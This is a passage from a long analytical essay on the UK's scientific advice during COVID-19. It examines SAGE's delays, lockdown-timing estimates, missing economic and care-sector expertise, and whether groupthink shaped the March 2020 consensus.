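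By 16 March SAGE had a more definite objective, which was to keep the number of critically ill patients within the capacity of the National Health Service (NHS). It recorded that day that the capacity figures were "now clear". Modellers needed those figures to judge whether a given peak was tolerable. The figures depended on beds and equipment, not on the biology of the virus, so officials could have started collecting them in February.

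### Deliberating

Agreement took little time by comparison, at least in March. School closures are the best measure of this. On 16 March SAGE still regarded them as one of the less effective single measures and asked the modellers for further work. On 18 March it advised closing schools nationally as soon as practicable. Reaching consensus therefore took two days at most, and probably less, because the modellers spent some of that time on calculations. In two days, infections grow by a factor of 1.3 or 1.6, depending on the doubling time.

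Another three days passed between SPI-M-O's new estimate of the doubling time and SAGE's adoption of it. In three days, infections would grow by a factor of 1.5 or 2.0, depending on the doubling time. This delay is harder to excuse, since the modellers could have telephoned ministers' advisers with such an important number as soon as they trusted it. Perhaps they did, but the minutes would not record a call.

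Deliberation looks slower if measured from 3 February, when SPI-M-O was already examining quarantines, school closures and home isolation. On 25 February, SAGE discussed a paper that modelled four such measures, and on 5 March it recommended dates for some of them. It is unclear how much of that month the scientists spent seeking agreement and how much they spent waiting for evidence.

Whitty defended waiting for evidence in some cases. He told the Inquiry that the precautionary principle, the idea of acting before the evidence is complete, is useful for measures with almost no disadvantages, such as washing hands. Closing schools or confining people to their homes does serious harm, so he did not think the principle settled when to take those steps. But waiting also has disadvantages. On 18 March SAGE acknowledged that reliable data on the existing measures would arrive too late to help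 it judge whether the NHS needed further measures.

### Deciding

Ministers acted on the advice of 5 March within the period that SAGE had suggested. On 12 March they asked people with symptoms to stay at home, and on 16 March, 11 days after the advice, they extended this to whole households. If those measures came too late, the fault lay mostly in the advice and the poor data behind it.

Ministers bear more of the responsibility for the week that followed. SAGE had asked for additional social distancing as soon as possible, and the government responded the same day, but with voluntary guidance. It then closed schools, pubs and restaurants before ordering people to stay at home. Hallett found that none of the four governments had planned for a possible mandatory lockdown or worked out from the outset how they would impose and lift strict measures. They therefore had to work out what a lockdown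 involved while deciding whether to impose one.

### What a week's delay cost in lives

Hallett's estimate that an earlier lockdown would have prevented 23,000 deaths concerns that final week. It comes from *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock and colleagues, 2021). The team, based at Imperial College London and including Ferguson, fitted a model of transmission in care homes and the wider community to data from the English regions. Moving the lockdown a week earlier in the model reduced deaths up to 1 July 2020 from 48,600 to 25,600, while moving it a week later raised them to 132,800.

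The model's range for the lower figure is 15,900 to 38,400 deaths. Compared with 48,600, this means an earlier lockdown would have prevented about 10,000 to 33,000 deaths. That range covers the uncertainty within the model, but the result also depends on assumptions that might be wrong. One is that people would have obeyed an order on 16 March as well as they obeyed one on 23 March, when the danger was more obvious.

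The estimate also covers only the first wave. Knock and colleagues point out that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, which the government could have avoided by bringing its autumn measures forward. Since ministers acted late that autumn, some of the people an earlier lockdown would have saved in the spring might have died in the winter.

Another model gives a higher figure. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* moved both voluntary distancing and the lockdown a week earlier, and found 74% fewer confirmed cases and about 34,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 June. In the model, England could also have left full lockdown after 35 days instead of 69. Moving both measures two weeks earlier reduced cases by 93%. The doubling formula gives both percentages for a doubling time of about 3.6 days, so the result depends closely on how fast confirmed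 cases grew. Laboratories were expanding testing during March, which may have made the epidemic appear to grow faster than it did.

The two models differ partly in what they bring forward. "A week earlier" can mean moving only the order of 23 March, or also moving the voluntary measures that preceded it. In February 2026, Ed Humpherson, who heads the regulator of UK official statistics, raised the choice of comparison with the Inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah. In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* (2026), Humpherson objected that the Inquiry's executive summary might mislead readers about what the figure of 23,000 referred to, though he acknowledged that Knock and colleagues had not explicitly set out the comparison. Connah replied in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, noting that the regulator was not questioning the Inquiry's conclusions on the timing of lockdowns.

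Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two Oxford academics, accused the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as historical fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. They have a point about the wording, because the Inquiry's short summary states that there "would have been" about 23,000 fewer deaths and gives no range. But the saving may have been larger or smaller than 23,000, and it is hard to see how a week of such rapid growth could have made no difference to the first wave. The evidence that an earlier lockdown would have reduced first-wave deaths is much stronger than the evidence for any particular number.

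### Autumn 2020

By the autumn, the scientists understood the virus better and had far more data. In September, SAGE recommended a "circuit breaker", a short lockdown to interrupt the growth of infections. Angela McLean, then the Ministry of Defence's chief scientific adviser, told the Inquiry that the government first heard this advice at a meeting on 20 September. She did not remember Johnson "saying anything" in response. Scientists again recommended a package of measures the next day, according to the Morning Star report *Boris Johnson went blank when scientists repeatedly called for circuit-breaker, inquiry told*.

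England's second lockdown began on 5 November, 45 days after the meeting of 21 September. Even if infections double only every two weeks, they grow about ninefold in 45 days unless slowed. The government did introduce weaker measures, including the "rule of six" limit on the size of gatherings, but SAGE had warned that these were unlikely to be effective. According to the Inquiry's summary, reposted in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), Johnson repeatedly changed his mind about tougher restrictions during September and October. The summary adds that ministers may reject scientific advice, but must clearly understand their reasons and the likely consequences.

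The other UK governments took different lengths of time to act. The Welsh Government received advice on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, and began a two-week "firebreak" 18 days later. Northern Ireland introduced a four-week circuit breaker on 16 October, although its advisers had called for six weeks. Scotland quickly imposed strict local measures, and its cases rose more gradually. The epidemics in the four nations were not identical, so the comparison is loose, but a shortage of scientific evidence does not explain the differences in their responses.

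The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that a circuit breaker in late September or early October could have shortened England's November lockdown, or possibly avoided it. However, *Association of tiered restrictions and a second lockdown with COVID-19 deaths*, a modelling study, compared several dates for an autumn lockdown and found that 5 November was close to the date that would prevent the most deaths. It projected that a four-week lockdown would have a strong but temporary effect, so the benefit of starting earlier might fade earlier in the winter. Its projections relied on transmission rates as of early December, and they soon became outdated as the more transmissible Alpha variant spread. The study weakens the claim that an earlier lockdown would have saved more lives over the whole winter, but it does not explain why ministers took six weeks to choose a lockdown.

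### The wait for a public vaccine meeting

In the United States, part of the wait for a vaccine was deliberate. In December 2020, the FDA's vaccine advisory committee (VRBPAC) met 20 days after Pfizer and BioNTech applied for authorisation, and the FDA authorised their vaccine the next day. Rules under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) normally require at least 15 days' notice of a committee meeting, so the FDA could not have held one much sooner without an exception.

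The FDA's reviewers spent most of the 20 days analysing the trial data, so the meeting itself did not cause a 20-day delay. Britain approved the same vaccine on 2 December, nine days before the United States, after its regulator had taken expert advice in private. The British regulator had also begun reviewing the data in stages before the trial was complete, so the nine-day gap is a poor measure of how much the public meeting delayed the American decision.

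Critics of the wait argued that the FDA should have convened its committee sooner or done without it, because more than 2,000 Americans a day were dying of COVID-19 in early December. Defenders of the meeting replied that many Americans feared political interference in the approval, and that a vaccine would achieve little if people refused to take it. The meeting let outside experts examine the evidence in public. It also revealed a disagreement about age, since some of the members who voted against the vaccine objected to including 16- and 17-year-olds, on whom there were few data.

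It is very hard to establish how many people accepted the vaccine because of the meeting, but the harm from the wait was limited. The first doses were scarce, recipients needed two of them three weeks apart, and the manufacturer could keep producing vaccine while the FDA deliberated. Authorising it a few days earlier would have protected some people a few days earlier, but it would not have stopped the epidemic's growth at once, as a lockdown might. In Britain in March 2020, infections would have grown 16-fold during a 20-day wait before restrictions if they doubled every five days, and about 100-fold if they doubled every three.

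## Who sits on the body and which expertise is missing

An advisory body that must answer within days can hear from only a limited number of people. Critics of SAGE often said that its membership was not diverse enough, but they meant different things. Some wanted more disciplines, such as economics or ethics. Others wanted scientists from more universities, or with different methods, in fields that SAGE already covered. Critics also complained that nobody spoke for particular places, or for the people whom the virus and the restrictions hit hardest.

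Adding a discipline lets a group answer questions on which it would otherwise have to guess, as the modellers guessed how many households would comply with quarantine. But specialists from different fields take longer to understand one another, and fewer members can check any one claim. Adding a second team in the same field lets the group compare independent estimates and catch errors, but it may have to wait for the slower team. People from an affected place or group may know things that the data do not yet show, such as how often care workers move between homes. However, including them makes the meeting larger, and some may feel obliged to defend an interest. American law also requires balance in the points of view on a committee.

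### How SAGE found its first participants

In January 2020 Vallance and Whitty chose the first participants in consultation with the SAGE secretariat, though Vallance could not remember the details. The first three meetings mainly concerned the nature, origin and symptoms of the virus, events in China, and the travel routes by which the virus might spread. The two chairs therefore wanted specialists in infectious disease, along with the chief scientific advisers of departments such as transport and the environment. They also looked for people who had worked on earlier emergencies such as Ebola. James Rubin, a psychologist who became the first chair of SPI-B, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that he thought they had invited him because Vallance knew of him through his membership of NERVTAG and his part in SAGE exercises.

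This method was fast and brought in people used to working in a crisis. Vallance thought the range of scientific opinion was generally sufficient, but he acknowledged that people under pressure tend to turn to advisers they know, and that this had happened at the beginning. He did not think the early participants included enough people from ethnic minorities and other disadvantaged groups.

The sub-groups had even less time to look for people. Catherine Noakes told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that she and her colleagues had under a week to find experts for the Environmental Modelling Group. Lucy Yardley, a health psychologist who co-chaired SPI-B from April 2020, said there was no time or money for a systematic search, and that only people who could take substantial time away from their jobs and homes could contribute much. A well-qualified scientist with a heavy clinical workload or children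 at home might therefore have been unable to serve, even if officials had known about them. Paying for experts' time would help more with clinical workloads than with childcare.

### Two universities and the modelling group

Leon Danon, a disease modeller at the University of Bristol, joined SPI-M-O slightly later than its core members. In his *Questionnaire response* (2023) to the Inquiry, he recalled that the group invited him at the end of February 2020 to present an epidemic model he had built with three colleagues. He attended every meeting after that. Danon complained that modellers from Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine dominated the group. He thought its advice would have been more robust if a broader set of experts had been able to provide analysis from the start. Thomas House of the University of Manchester complained more strongly that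 Imperial was "overwhelmingly dominant" throughout the pandemic, including in publication, funding and data.

Neil Ferguson, who led much of Imperial's work, disagreed in the *Second Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023). He argued that a large centre can afford technical staff and equipment that small teams cannot, and can coordinate its response to urgent requests. He also pointed out that no other country had used as many modelling groups as Britain, and many had relied on only one. Even the earliest SAGE meetings included scientists from Oxford, Edinburgh and King's College London.

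Danon and Ferguson could both be right, because the number of teams in a group does not show how much each one influenced its conclusions. By Ferguson's account, in mid-February 2020 only Imperial and the London School had well-developed models that SPI-M-O could use to study restrictions. On 16 March he got approval for the modellers to use the NHS's situation reports for England. His team received the data from then on, and he believed the London School did too, but other teams had to wait, for reasons he did not know. That week the modellers were finding that the epidemic was growing much faster than they had assumed. Teams without the hospital data could do little to check the estimates of teams that had it, so SPI-M-O had fewer independent checks than its membership suggested.

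Ferguson also described a delay caused by waiting for several teams. On 11 February Imperial published its first estimate of the infection fatality ratio, the share of infected people who die. SPI-M-O did not include the ratio in a consensus statement until after 1 March, because it and SAGE wanted comparable results from independent groups. An earlier statement might not have made ministers act sooner, since Whitty had already warned Johnson how many people could die. Still, advisers could have passed on one team's figure as provisional while the others worked on theirs.

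Relying on a few people also meant that they had to do two jobs. Public Health England had little capacity for epidemiological analysis, so Ferguson, John Edmunds and Graham Medley presented much of the evidence to SAGE. Ferguson and Edmunds were also running the teams that produced some of it. Ferguson said this left them less time to think critically about strategy, and that they were plainly not independent of the work they were presenting. He suggested separating the people who analyse a crisis from those who scrutinise the analysis. That would give SAGE more independent criticism but require more experts when few had time to spare.

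SAGE had little access to modelling from private companies. Vallance arranged for a modeller at the drug company GSK to share results with SPI-M, and the actuaries' professional body attended a SAGE meeting in July 2020. Vallance did not know whether SAGE's policy of publishing whatever it used had discouraged companies from offering more.

### A register and open calls

Hallett wanted officials to find more of these people before an emergency. In Recommendation 3, she proposed that the Government Office for Science keep a register of experts from all four nations willing to advise in a broad range of emergencies. Officials would refresh it regularly through open calls, so that scientists could apply without already knowing anyone in government. Officials could also use the register to find chairs for sub-groups and replacements for tired participants during a long crisis. She suggested annual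 meetings to help the experts get to know one another.

In March 2026 the UK Government replied that the office already had a register for SAGE and would refresh it. The office would also revise how it selects experts during 2026, with practical steps to increase diversity. But the government described open calls only as a "longer-term ambition". It was concerned about the number of applicants, the work of assessing them and the difficulty of using a very long register in a crisis. It would explore options ranging from a call for every risk and discipline to calls that fill particular gaps.

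The government's objections to open calls are more convincing when a call covers every discipline than when it is narrow. If the register contained few modellers from outside London, for example, officials could advertise for them and receive a manageable number of applications. Without open calls, officials will depend largely on recommendations, which favour people who are well connected.

In *UK Covid-19 Inquiry*, its response to Hallett's report, the Scottish Government promised to send the Government Office for Science a list of proposed Scottish experts by 31 August 2026 and to refresh it every year. Scotland's chief scientific adviser is to draw up the list after consulting other science advisers, the Scottish Science Advisory Council and organisations that work to improve diversity in science. That is a wider search than two chairs could make in a few days in January 2020, but experts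 still need somebody to propose them.

Even a good register of experts will have gaps, as SAGE's lists did in 2020, and a scientist who has agreed to join may be busy when the emergency comes.

### Size and the voices of affected groups

Whitty told the Inquiry that inviting "every possible representative group" to SAGE would have made it "impossibly large" and left those present with less opportunity to challenge the science. In a two-hour meeting, increasing the number of participants from 20 to 40 cuts the average speaking time from six minutes each to three. SAGE's meetings did become very large, according to Vallance, but many of those attending were officials who were there to listen.

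Hallett accepted the danger of making SAGE too large but thought it could still have achieved a better balance of disciplines, backgrounds and experience. Whitty's argument is stronger against giving every affected group a seat than against replacing one of several specialists in the same field with someone from a missing field, which would keep the meeting the same size.

Sub-groups could also add expertise without enlarging the main meeting. The chair of the ethnicity sub-group, a general practitioner, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that its members included researchers and people working with ethnic minority populations. The sub-group examined why some groups faced higher risks, including the effects of housing and occupation, and later studied vaccine uptake. But the sub-group came late. The government's list of participants, *Coronavirus (COVID-19) response* (2020), first appeared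 on 4 May, and according to its update log, officials added the ethnicity sub-group no earlier than mid-July, after the first wave.

Care homes had a similar problem in government more generally, although about a fifth of all UK deaths involving COVID-19 between March 2020 and February 2022 occurred in them. According to the Institute for Government's *Five things we learned from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry report*, the NHS had a strong single voice when ministers weighed priorities, while the care sector had none. Stephen Powis, the medical director of the NHS in England, also participated in SAGE.

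It is uncertain how much a seat for the care sector would have changed SAGE's advice. Ferguson said he and Edmunds had stressed infection control in care homes at SAGE meetings in February 2020. His team added care homes to its main models in May, once it had the time and the data. Somebody who knew the sector well might have helped the modellers get those data sooner. But SAGE could have asked such a person for evidence without making them a permanent participant.

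The Scottish Government's COVID-19 advisory group also drew its members from existing networks. It had no direct representation of vulnerable groups and no direct expertise in ethics or health economics.

### Seats for the devolved governments

Health is a devolved responsibility in the UK, so Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland made many of their own decisions about the virus. Their access to SAGE was uneven at first. Jim McMenamin of Health Protection Scotland attended the first meeting. Officials invited Wales's chief scientific adviser, Peter Halligan, but he did not go because health was outside his remit. Rob Orford, the Welsh adviser who did cover health, had raised this problem in August 2019. He questioned the arrangement again on 5 February 2020, observed his first meeting six days later and became a participant in March.

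Northern Ireland was not invited to the first meeting. It also had no government-wide chief scientific adviser, so it did not get the minutes through the network by which Scotland and Wales received them. Its Chief Medical Officer began observing meetings on 7 February, and Ian Young joined as a full participant on 29 March, after sick leave.

Geography sometimes matters to the science, even though SAGE is not meant to represent places and much of what it needed to know about the virus was the same everywhere. Young, for example, stressed at SAGE that Northern Ireland shared an island with the Republic of Ireland and was epidemiologically separate from Great Britain. A local representative can also explain the advice at home, including the doubts that short minutes leave out.

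In Recommendation 2, Hallett proposes that the three devolved governments nominate a small number of representatives to attend SAGE from the start of any emergency. SAGE would decide whether they took part in the debate or only observed, based on their expertise. Vallance also saw a good case for inviting them from the first meeting.

The UK Government says it has already made the necessary changes. It will invite the three devolved governments' chief scientific advisers to observe from the outset. When the emergency concerns human or animal health, it will also invite their chief medical officers or chief veterinary officers. The UK's Chief Scientific Adviser will decide who becomes a participant. Scotland has agreed that its chief scientific adviser will be its lead attendee at first, with colleagues joining as the emergency requires.

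This differs slightly from Hallett's proposal, because it assigns seats by office instead of asking each government whom to send. Officials also chose by office in January 2020, and the Welsh adviser they invited did not deal with health. Inviting the chief medical officers solves that problem for a pandemic. In other emergencies, the chief scientific advisers may ask to send a deputy or bring more officials, and will need to do so promptly if the subject is outside their remit.

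Earlier seats on SAGE would probably have improved the flow of information but might not have led to earlier action. Scotland had somebody at SAGE from the first meeting, yet Hallett criticised all four governments for wasting February. Nicola Sturgeon, then Scotland's First Minister, complained that her ministers could not question SAGE's scientists directly, which was partly why she set up the Scottish advisory group.

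### The missing economic advice

The largest gap was in economics. SAGE's scientists recognised that restrictions would damage the economy but lacked the expertise to estimate by how much. One SPI-M-O modeller told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that ministers had never clearly stated the group's purpose. The modeller had assumed it was to save lives and reduce cases, and said ministers should have told the group clearly if they also wanted it to consider the wider economy.

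No equivalent body existed for economists, so ministers relied mainly on the Treasury, Britain's finance ministry. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 06 November 2023* (2023), Clare Lombardelli, the Treasury's chief economic adviser, confirmed that it had no estimate of the overall cost of a lockdown or of the cost of not locking down.

She explained that the cost of a lockdown is the difference between the economy with it and the economy without it. Without a lockdown, the virus would still be spreading and many people would avoid shops and restaurants anyway, so the economy of 2019 is the wrong comparison. The Treasury did not know how far infections would rise or how people would react, so it did not think it could calculate the difference. It could answer narrower questions, such as how many parents would be unable to work if schools closed, and it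 tracked card spending and restaurant bookings to see what people were doing.

These are good reasons not to trust a single figure, but the Treasury could have given ministers a range. SPI-M-O did not know how people would behave either, and it presented scenarios based on different assumptions. The Economics Observatory's *How did Treasury policy-makers approach the economic response to Covid-19* argues that officials who reject formal models still have to make assumptions about how the epidemic and the economy affect each other, but make them less openly. The article favours models that combine the two, and says even crude ones could have shown that reducing infections sometimes also helps the economy. It claims that nobody in government was using such models. Lombardelli later testified that the Treasury had built some, but that they were not very useful for deciding which restrictions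 to impose and when.

The lack of a comparison mattered in September 2020, when SAGE recommended a circuit breaker. In a briefing, the Treasury advised the Chancellor, Rishi Sunak, to "push back strongly" at a ministerial meeting on 21 September. The briefing predicted severe economic effects from a circuit breaker but did not analyse the economic effects of not having one. Lombardelli said that other papers may have covered this, and that the Treasury regularly told ministers that the virus itself was harming the economy.

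SAGE met on the same day. In its minutes, it told policymakers to consider the economic effects too, and stated that this work was under way "under the auspices of the Chief Economist". Lombardelli told the Inquiry that nobody had checked the wording with her and that she did not know what work the minutes referred to. SAGE therefore believed that somebody else was doing the economic analysis, but in October Johnson, the Prime Minister, was still asking for it: "Please can I see some SERIOUS economic analysis".

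### Economists inside SAGE or beside it

The Treasury's most senior official, Tom Scholar, raised the idea of putting a senior economist on SAGE in late March 2020. Vallance did not want to formally add economics to the group. He noticed that participants tended to stray into the subject, and suggested that an economist attend to steer them away from inaccuracies and tell them that others were considering the economic questions. Vanessa MacDougall, the Treasury's deputy chief economic adviser, began attending as an observer on 31 March.

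Making economists full members would have helped the science. Infections change how people spend their money, and going out to spend it spreads infections, so epidemiologists and economists need to test each other's assumptions. The Treasury's handling of a "toy model", a simplified epidemic model for teaching officials, shows the risk of working apart. Angela McLean found that the Treasury had altered the model after she checked it, and she refused to endorse any results the Treasury produced with it.

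But adding economists would have made SAGE larger and its advice harder to keep separate from policy. A group that estimates both the deaths a lockdown prevents and the jobs it destroys is close to recommending whether to have one, and ministers are supposed to make that judgement.

Wales did bring economists into its advisory system. In July 2020, its Technical Advisory Group gained a socio-economic sub-group, chaired by the Welsh Government's chief economist. The sub-group concentrated on medium- and long-term effects, and its chair said that uncertainty limited how far experts could calculate the full costs and benefits of restrictions. Hallett found little evidence of substantive economic modelling reaching ministers in any of the four nations, so including economists in the advisory structure was evidently not enough to produce it.

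Vallance preferred a separate economic group, either a counterpart to SAGE or a smaller modelling group that he called "SPI-E". Officials and economists discussed the idea at a seminar on 5 June 2020. They also considered a single model for health and the economy, but the economists rejected it. Lombardelli explained that such a model would also have had to cover education, inequality and other public services. The government considered an economic group again in October, but did not set one up. The Treasury did form a partnership with the Royal Economic Society that brought in outside economists, but they did not meet weekly or answer formal commissions as SAGE did.

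Bunn (2023), in *Treasury accused of 'pure dogma' by Patrick Vallance in pandemic notes*, reported Vallance's complaint that the Treasury's economic analysis lacked transparency. Vallance told the Inquiry that he did not know what economic advice ministers were receiving and could not see the basis for claims made in meetings. He also saw little evidence that economists had understood that rising infections alone would harm the economy. Lombardelli's testimony contradicts this, and outsiders cannot easily settle the matter because the Treasury published only some of its analysis. A separate group with outside members could have tested the Treasury's reasoning at the time.

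A parallel body is the better remedy, because it would let experts challenge the Treasury without enlarging SAGE, and it would leave ministers to balance health against other aims. It would also need close links with SAGE. In 2020 the health and economic analyses were combined only when they reached the Prime Minister, too late to reconcile their assumptions. Two separate bodies could easily repeat that mistake unless they worked from the same scenarios, including one without new restrictions, and some of their modellers worked together. Vallance suggested that a national pandemic preparedness centre, based in universities, could explore how to combine scientific and economic advice before the next emergency.

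## Groupthink and the use of consensus

A committee can have the right experts and still fail to use what they know. Critics of SAGE often called this groupthink. Strictly, groupthink is a group's failure to test its view because its members want to agree, though many people apply the word to any group that agreed and turned out to be wrong. The distinction matters because a group that went wrong through poor data needs better data, which more debate will not provide.

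### Janis's theory and how it has fared

In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the American psychologist Irving Janis described groupthink as a way of thinking in close-knit groups in which members' "strivings for unanimity override their motivation to realistically appraise alternative courses of action". One of his main examples was the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba that President Kennedy approved in 1961. Janis thought the danger was greatest when a group was cohesive, under stress and cut off from outsiders, and its leader stated a preference early. Members then keep their doubts to themselves and mistake one another's silence for consent.

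Experiments have supported only part of Janis's theory of groupthink. Matie Flowers (1977) gave teams of students a fictional crisis in a school district to solve. Teams proposed more solutions, and used more of the available facts, when the leader held back and encouraged everyone to speak. It made no difference whether the members already knew one another. Carrie Leana (1985) also found that teams considered fewer options when the leader stated a preference. But in her experiment the cohesive teams shared more information than the others, which is the opposite of what Janis predicted.

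Studies of real decisions have had similar results. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (1992) compared historians' accounts of government decisions, including cases that Janis had used. Poor procedures were associated with the symptoms of groupthink, but cohesion and stress were not. Roderick Kramer (1998) re-examined the Bay of Pigs decision using records that had become available since Janis wrote, and argued that political calculation explained it better than a wish for harmony. None of this evidence is very strong, because students solving an invented problem have little at stake and historians judge decisions already knowing the outcome.

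Several SAGE scientists had worked together in earlier emergencies, but this evidence suggests that their closeness is not a reliable sign of groupthink. It is more useful to ask how the chairs ran the discussion and whether anyone contradicted them.

### Other reasons why experts agree

Sometimes experts agree because the evidence is good. On 17 September 2020, SAGE stated with high confidence that infections were rising rapidly across the UK. Delays in testing had made the usual figures hard to interpret, but two large surveys that did not depend on the testing system also showed a rapid rise. The Government Office for Science quoted this advice in its closing submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry.

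Experts can also share an error when everyone speaks openly. In mid-March 2020 the modellers' data were five to seven days old, and more debate could not have fixed that delay.

Advisers may also neglect an option because they expect ministers to reject it. This self-censorship differs from the kind Janis described, because the advisers are trying to stay useful to ministers and may be willing to argue with one another about everything else.

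A shared source of error can remove the benefit of a majority vote. Suppose 15 advisers vote on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60% chance of being right. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 79% of the time. If they all take their answer from one model that is right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 60% of the time. The table adds two intermediate cases, in which the advisers are split equally among several models that err independently.

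| Separate models behind the 15 votes | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 15 | 79% |

The effect on a unanimous vote is much larger. If a minister initially considers either answer equally likely, and 15 independent advisers then all give the same answer, the odds that they are right are about 438 to 1. If all 15 have relied on the same model, the odds are 3 to 2, although the minister sees the same unanimous vote.

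Independence helps only if advisers do better than chance. If each has a 40% chance of being right, perhaps because they all trained on the wrong disease, the majority of a group of 15 independent advisers will be right only 21% of the time. Adding more advisers of the same kind would make the majority even less likely to be right.

In practice, scientific advisers seldom vote on a yes-or-no question, and discussing their reasons can correct mistakes that a vote would leave in place. Still, a minister who hears that the scientists are unanimous needs to know how many separate lines of evidence support their view.

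### The unanimous view of 13 March

On 13 March 2020, ten days before the lockdown, SAGE agreed unanimously that trying to suppress the virus completely would cause a second peak. The *SAGE 15 minutes* describe a second peak as a near certainty in countries such as China once they relaxed their measures.

The minutes give only the conclusion, but the usual argument for it is based on immunity. If each case infects 2.5 other people in a population with no immunity, the epidemic can keep growing until about 60% of people are immune. If a country suppresses the virus and only 5% of its people catch it, 95% are still susceptible when it lifts its measures. Each case then infects almost 2.4 others, and the epidemic grows again nearly as fast as before.

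Much of this was right. Britain's second wave, in the winter of 2020–21, hospitalised and killed more people than the first. China had an enormous wave after it abandoned its strict controls in December 2022.

The weak step in the argument was inferring from an expected second peak that suppression was not worth attempting. China's major wave came almost three years later, when vaccines existed. Even a delay of a few months gives a country time to expand testing and find treatments, as British researchers did with dexamethasone by June 2020. Nobody in March could be sure of a vaccine, but SAGE's leadership was aware of the possibility. According to GO-Science, Vallance had prompted a series of meetings on funding research into vaccines and treatments, which began on 27 January and included one on 13 March itself.

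The same minutes contain some evidence against groupthink. SAGE warned that the planned measures might not reduce demand on hospitals enough. It asked the modellers to look for stronger measures and to state how confident they were in the effects. It also wanted to compare British measures with those of other countries, such as Germany, and planned to discuss the consequences of a second peak at its next meeting. A group trying to protect its consensus would be unlikely to commission so much work that could upset it.

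The unanimity was still weaker evidence than it seemed. The minutes list 24 scientific experts, including one whose name officials removed. They included virologists, psychologists and the chief scientific advisers of several departments, most of whom had no epidemic model of their own. On this question they relied on the same theory of immunity and the work of a few modelling teams, so their views were not 24 independent judgements.

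### "Behavioural fatigue"

Whitty publicly gave another reason for waiting. At a press conference on 9 March, he said that if the government acted too early, people would "understandably get fatigued" and find the measures hard to sustain. He repeated the point on 12 March and attributed it to behavioural science. He said that people's enthusiasm might run out just as the epidemic peaked, so the government should act at the last reasonable moment.

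James Rubin, who chaired SAGE's behavioural sub-group, SPI-B, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that the idea of "behavioural fatigue" had not come from his group. SPI-B had discussed why people might struggle with particular measures, such as isolating at home, but it had not proposed any general law of fatigue and could not have predicted that enthusiasm would fade around the peak. Susan Michie, a health psychologist on SPI-B, said in her written statement that the term appeared in no theory of behaviour and that nobody had a way to measure it.

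Participants challenged Whitty at SAGE the day after his second press conference. According to Rubin, Whitty replied that people take fewer precautions as they come to feel less at risk. Rubin accepted the general point but doubted that it applied, because a severe epidemic would probably keep people worried. According to the minutes, there was some evidence, "not strong", that people find quarantine harder the longer it lasts, but difficulty in keeping up a behaviour is no reason to delay a measure that the epidemiology supports.

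The search for evidence continued by email that day. David Halpern, who directed the Behavioural Insights Team, a unit founded in the Cabinet Office, sent Whitty an article on the 1918 influenza pandemic. It reported that compliance had declined over time, but for several reasons, including hot weather and the end of compulsory rules. Rubin replied with polling from the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which showed that people worried less during the second wave. He added that this was not a good parallel, because by then people knew swine flu was usually mild. He told the Inquiry that it was unhelpful to label such different causes as fatigue.

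Nobody has established where the claim came from. In April, Halpern wrote to Rubin that his team was not the source and had pressed Vallance and Whitty for earlier and more specific social distancing. Another witness, Professor Costello, suggested to the Inquiry that Halpern or his team might have been responsible, then withdrew the suggestion while giving evidence. Rubin guessed at the time that Whitty had made a clumsy attempt at a metaphor, though he told the Inquiry he did not know.

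It is also hard to say how much the claim delayed the lockdown. Vallance assured Rubin on 14 March that behavioural science had not caused a delay. But according to The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report*, Hallett found that until 14 and 15 March Whitty and Vallance had advised waiting until nearer the peak, partly because they believed the public might tire. Matt Hancock, then health secretary, told MPs in 2021 that the "clear advice" had been that people would put up with a lockdown only for a limited period. The claim therefore probably affected the timing, even though it did not come from SPI-B.

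The public largely complied with the lockdown. SAGE had already agreed on 16 March to base its advice on the NHS's needs and the modelling, because evidence about compliance was so limited.

This episode does not fit Janis's theory well. Whitty co-chaired SAGE and had taken a public position, so Janis would have expected members to stay silent. Instead they contradicted Whitty the next day, and Rubin insisted that the minutes record the disagreement. The problem was that a claim about behavioural science had reached the public before the behavioural scientists could examine it.

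### The option that modellers studied late

John Edmunds told the Inquiry that SPI-M-O, the modelling sub-group, was slow to model lockdowns in detail. He was unsure whether such radical measures were "politically acceptable", so the modellers spent less time on them in early March than they should have. Hallett attributes this caution to the government's failure to state its objectives and its "red lines", the measures it would not consider.

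*Lessons from the UK's handling of Covid-19* (Michie, Ball, Wilsdon and colleagues, 2022) interprets the same events more harshly. It says the modellers did not study lockdowns, which China and Italy had already imposed, because they thought a lockdown was not an option. It quotes Edmunds's remark that politicians had devised the government's action plan of early March and "our job was to make it work". Two of the four authors, Michie and Robert West, had served on SPI-B, so they knew the system well but also had a stake in how people judged it.

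GO-Science warns against assuming that advisers ignored an approach just because the government did not adopt it. On 25 February SAGE considered a package of measures that might bring the reproduction number down to about one, so the modellers had already examined many parts of a lockdown. According to Edmunds's evidence, in early March they still lacked a detailed study of using such measures together, at full strength, for long enough to suppress the virus.

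The modellers had little time and spent it on the options they thought ministers might choose, and they did not hide a result. Each of them could have made that judgement alone, without pressure from the group. A livelier debate about the models they did build would not have corrected it, because someone needed to ask which options had not been modelled.

The same thing could happen even when advisers knew the government's plans. Before England lifted most of its remaining restrictions on 19 July 2021, SPI-M projected what would follow under different assumptions about how people would behave. According to Michie and colleagues, SPI-M did not show what would happen if the restrictions stayed, apparently because nobody had asked. The Treasury's briefing against a circuit breaker in September 2020 had a similar gap.

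### Parliament's charge

The best-known accusation of groupthink came from the House of Commons Health and Social Care Committee and Science and Technology Committee. Their report *Coronavirus*, published in October 2021, concluded that Britain had made a serious early error by trying to manage the spread of the virus through the population instead of stopping it. Scientists and ministers had agreed on this approach, and the MPs thought the consensus indicated "a degree of groupthink" that made Britain less open to methods used elsewhere.

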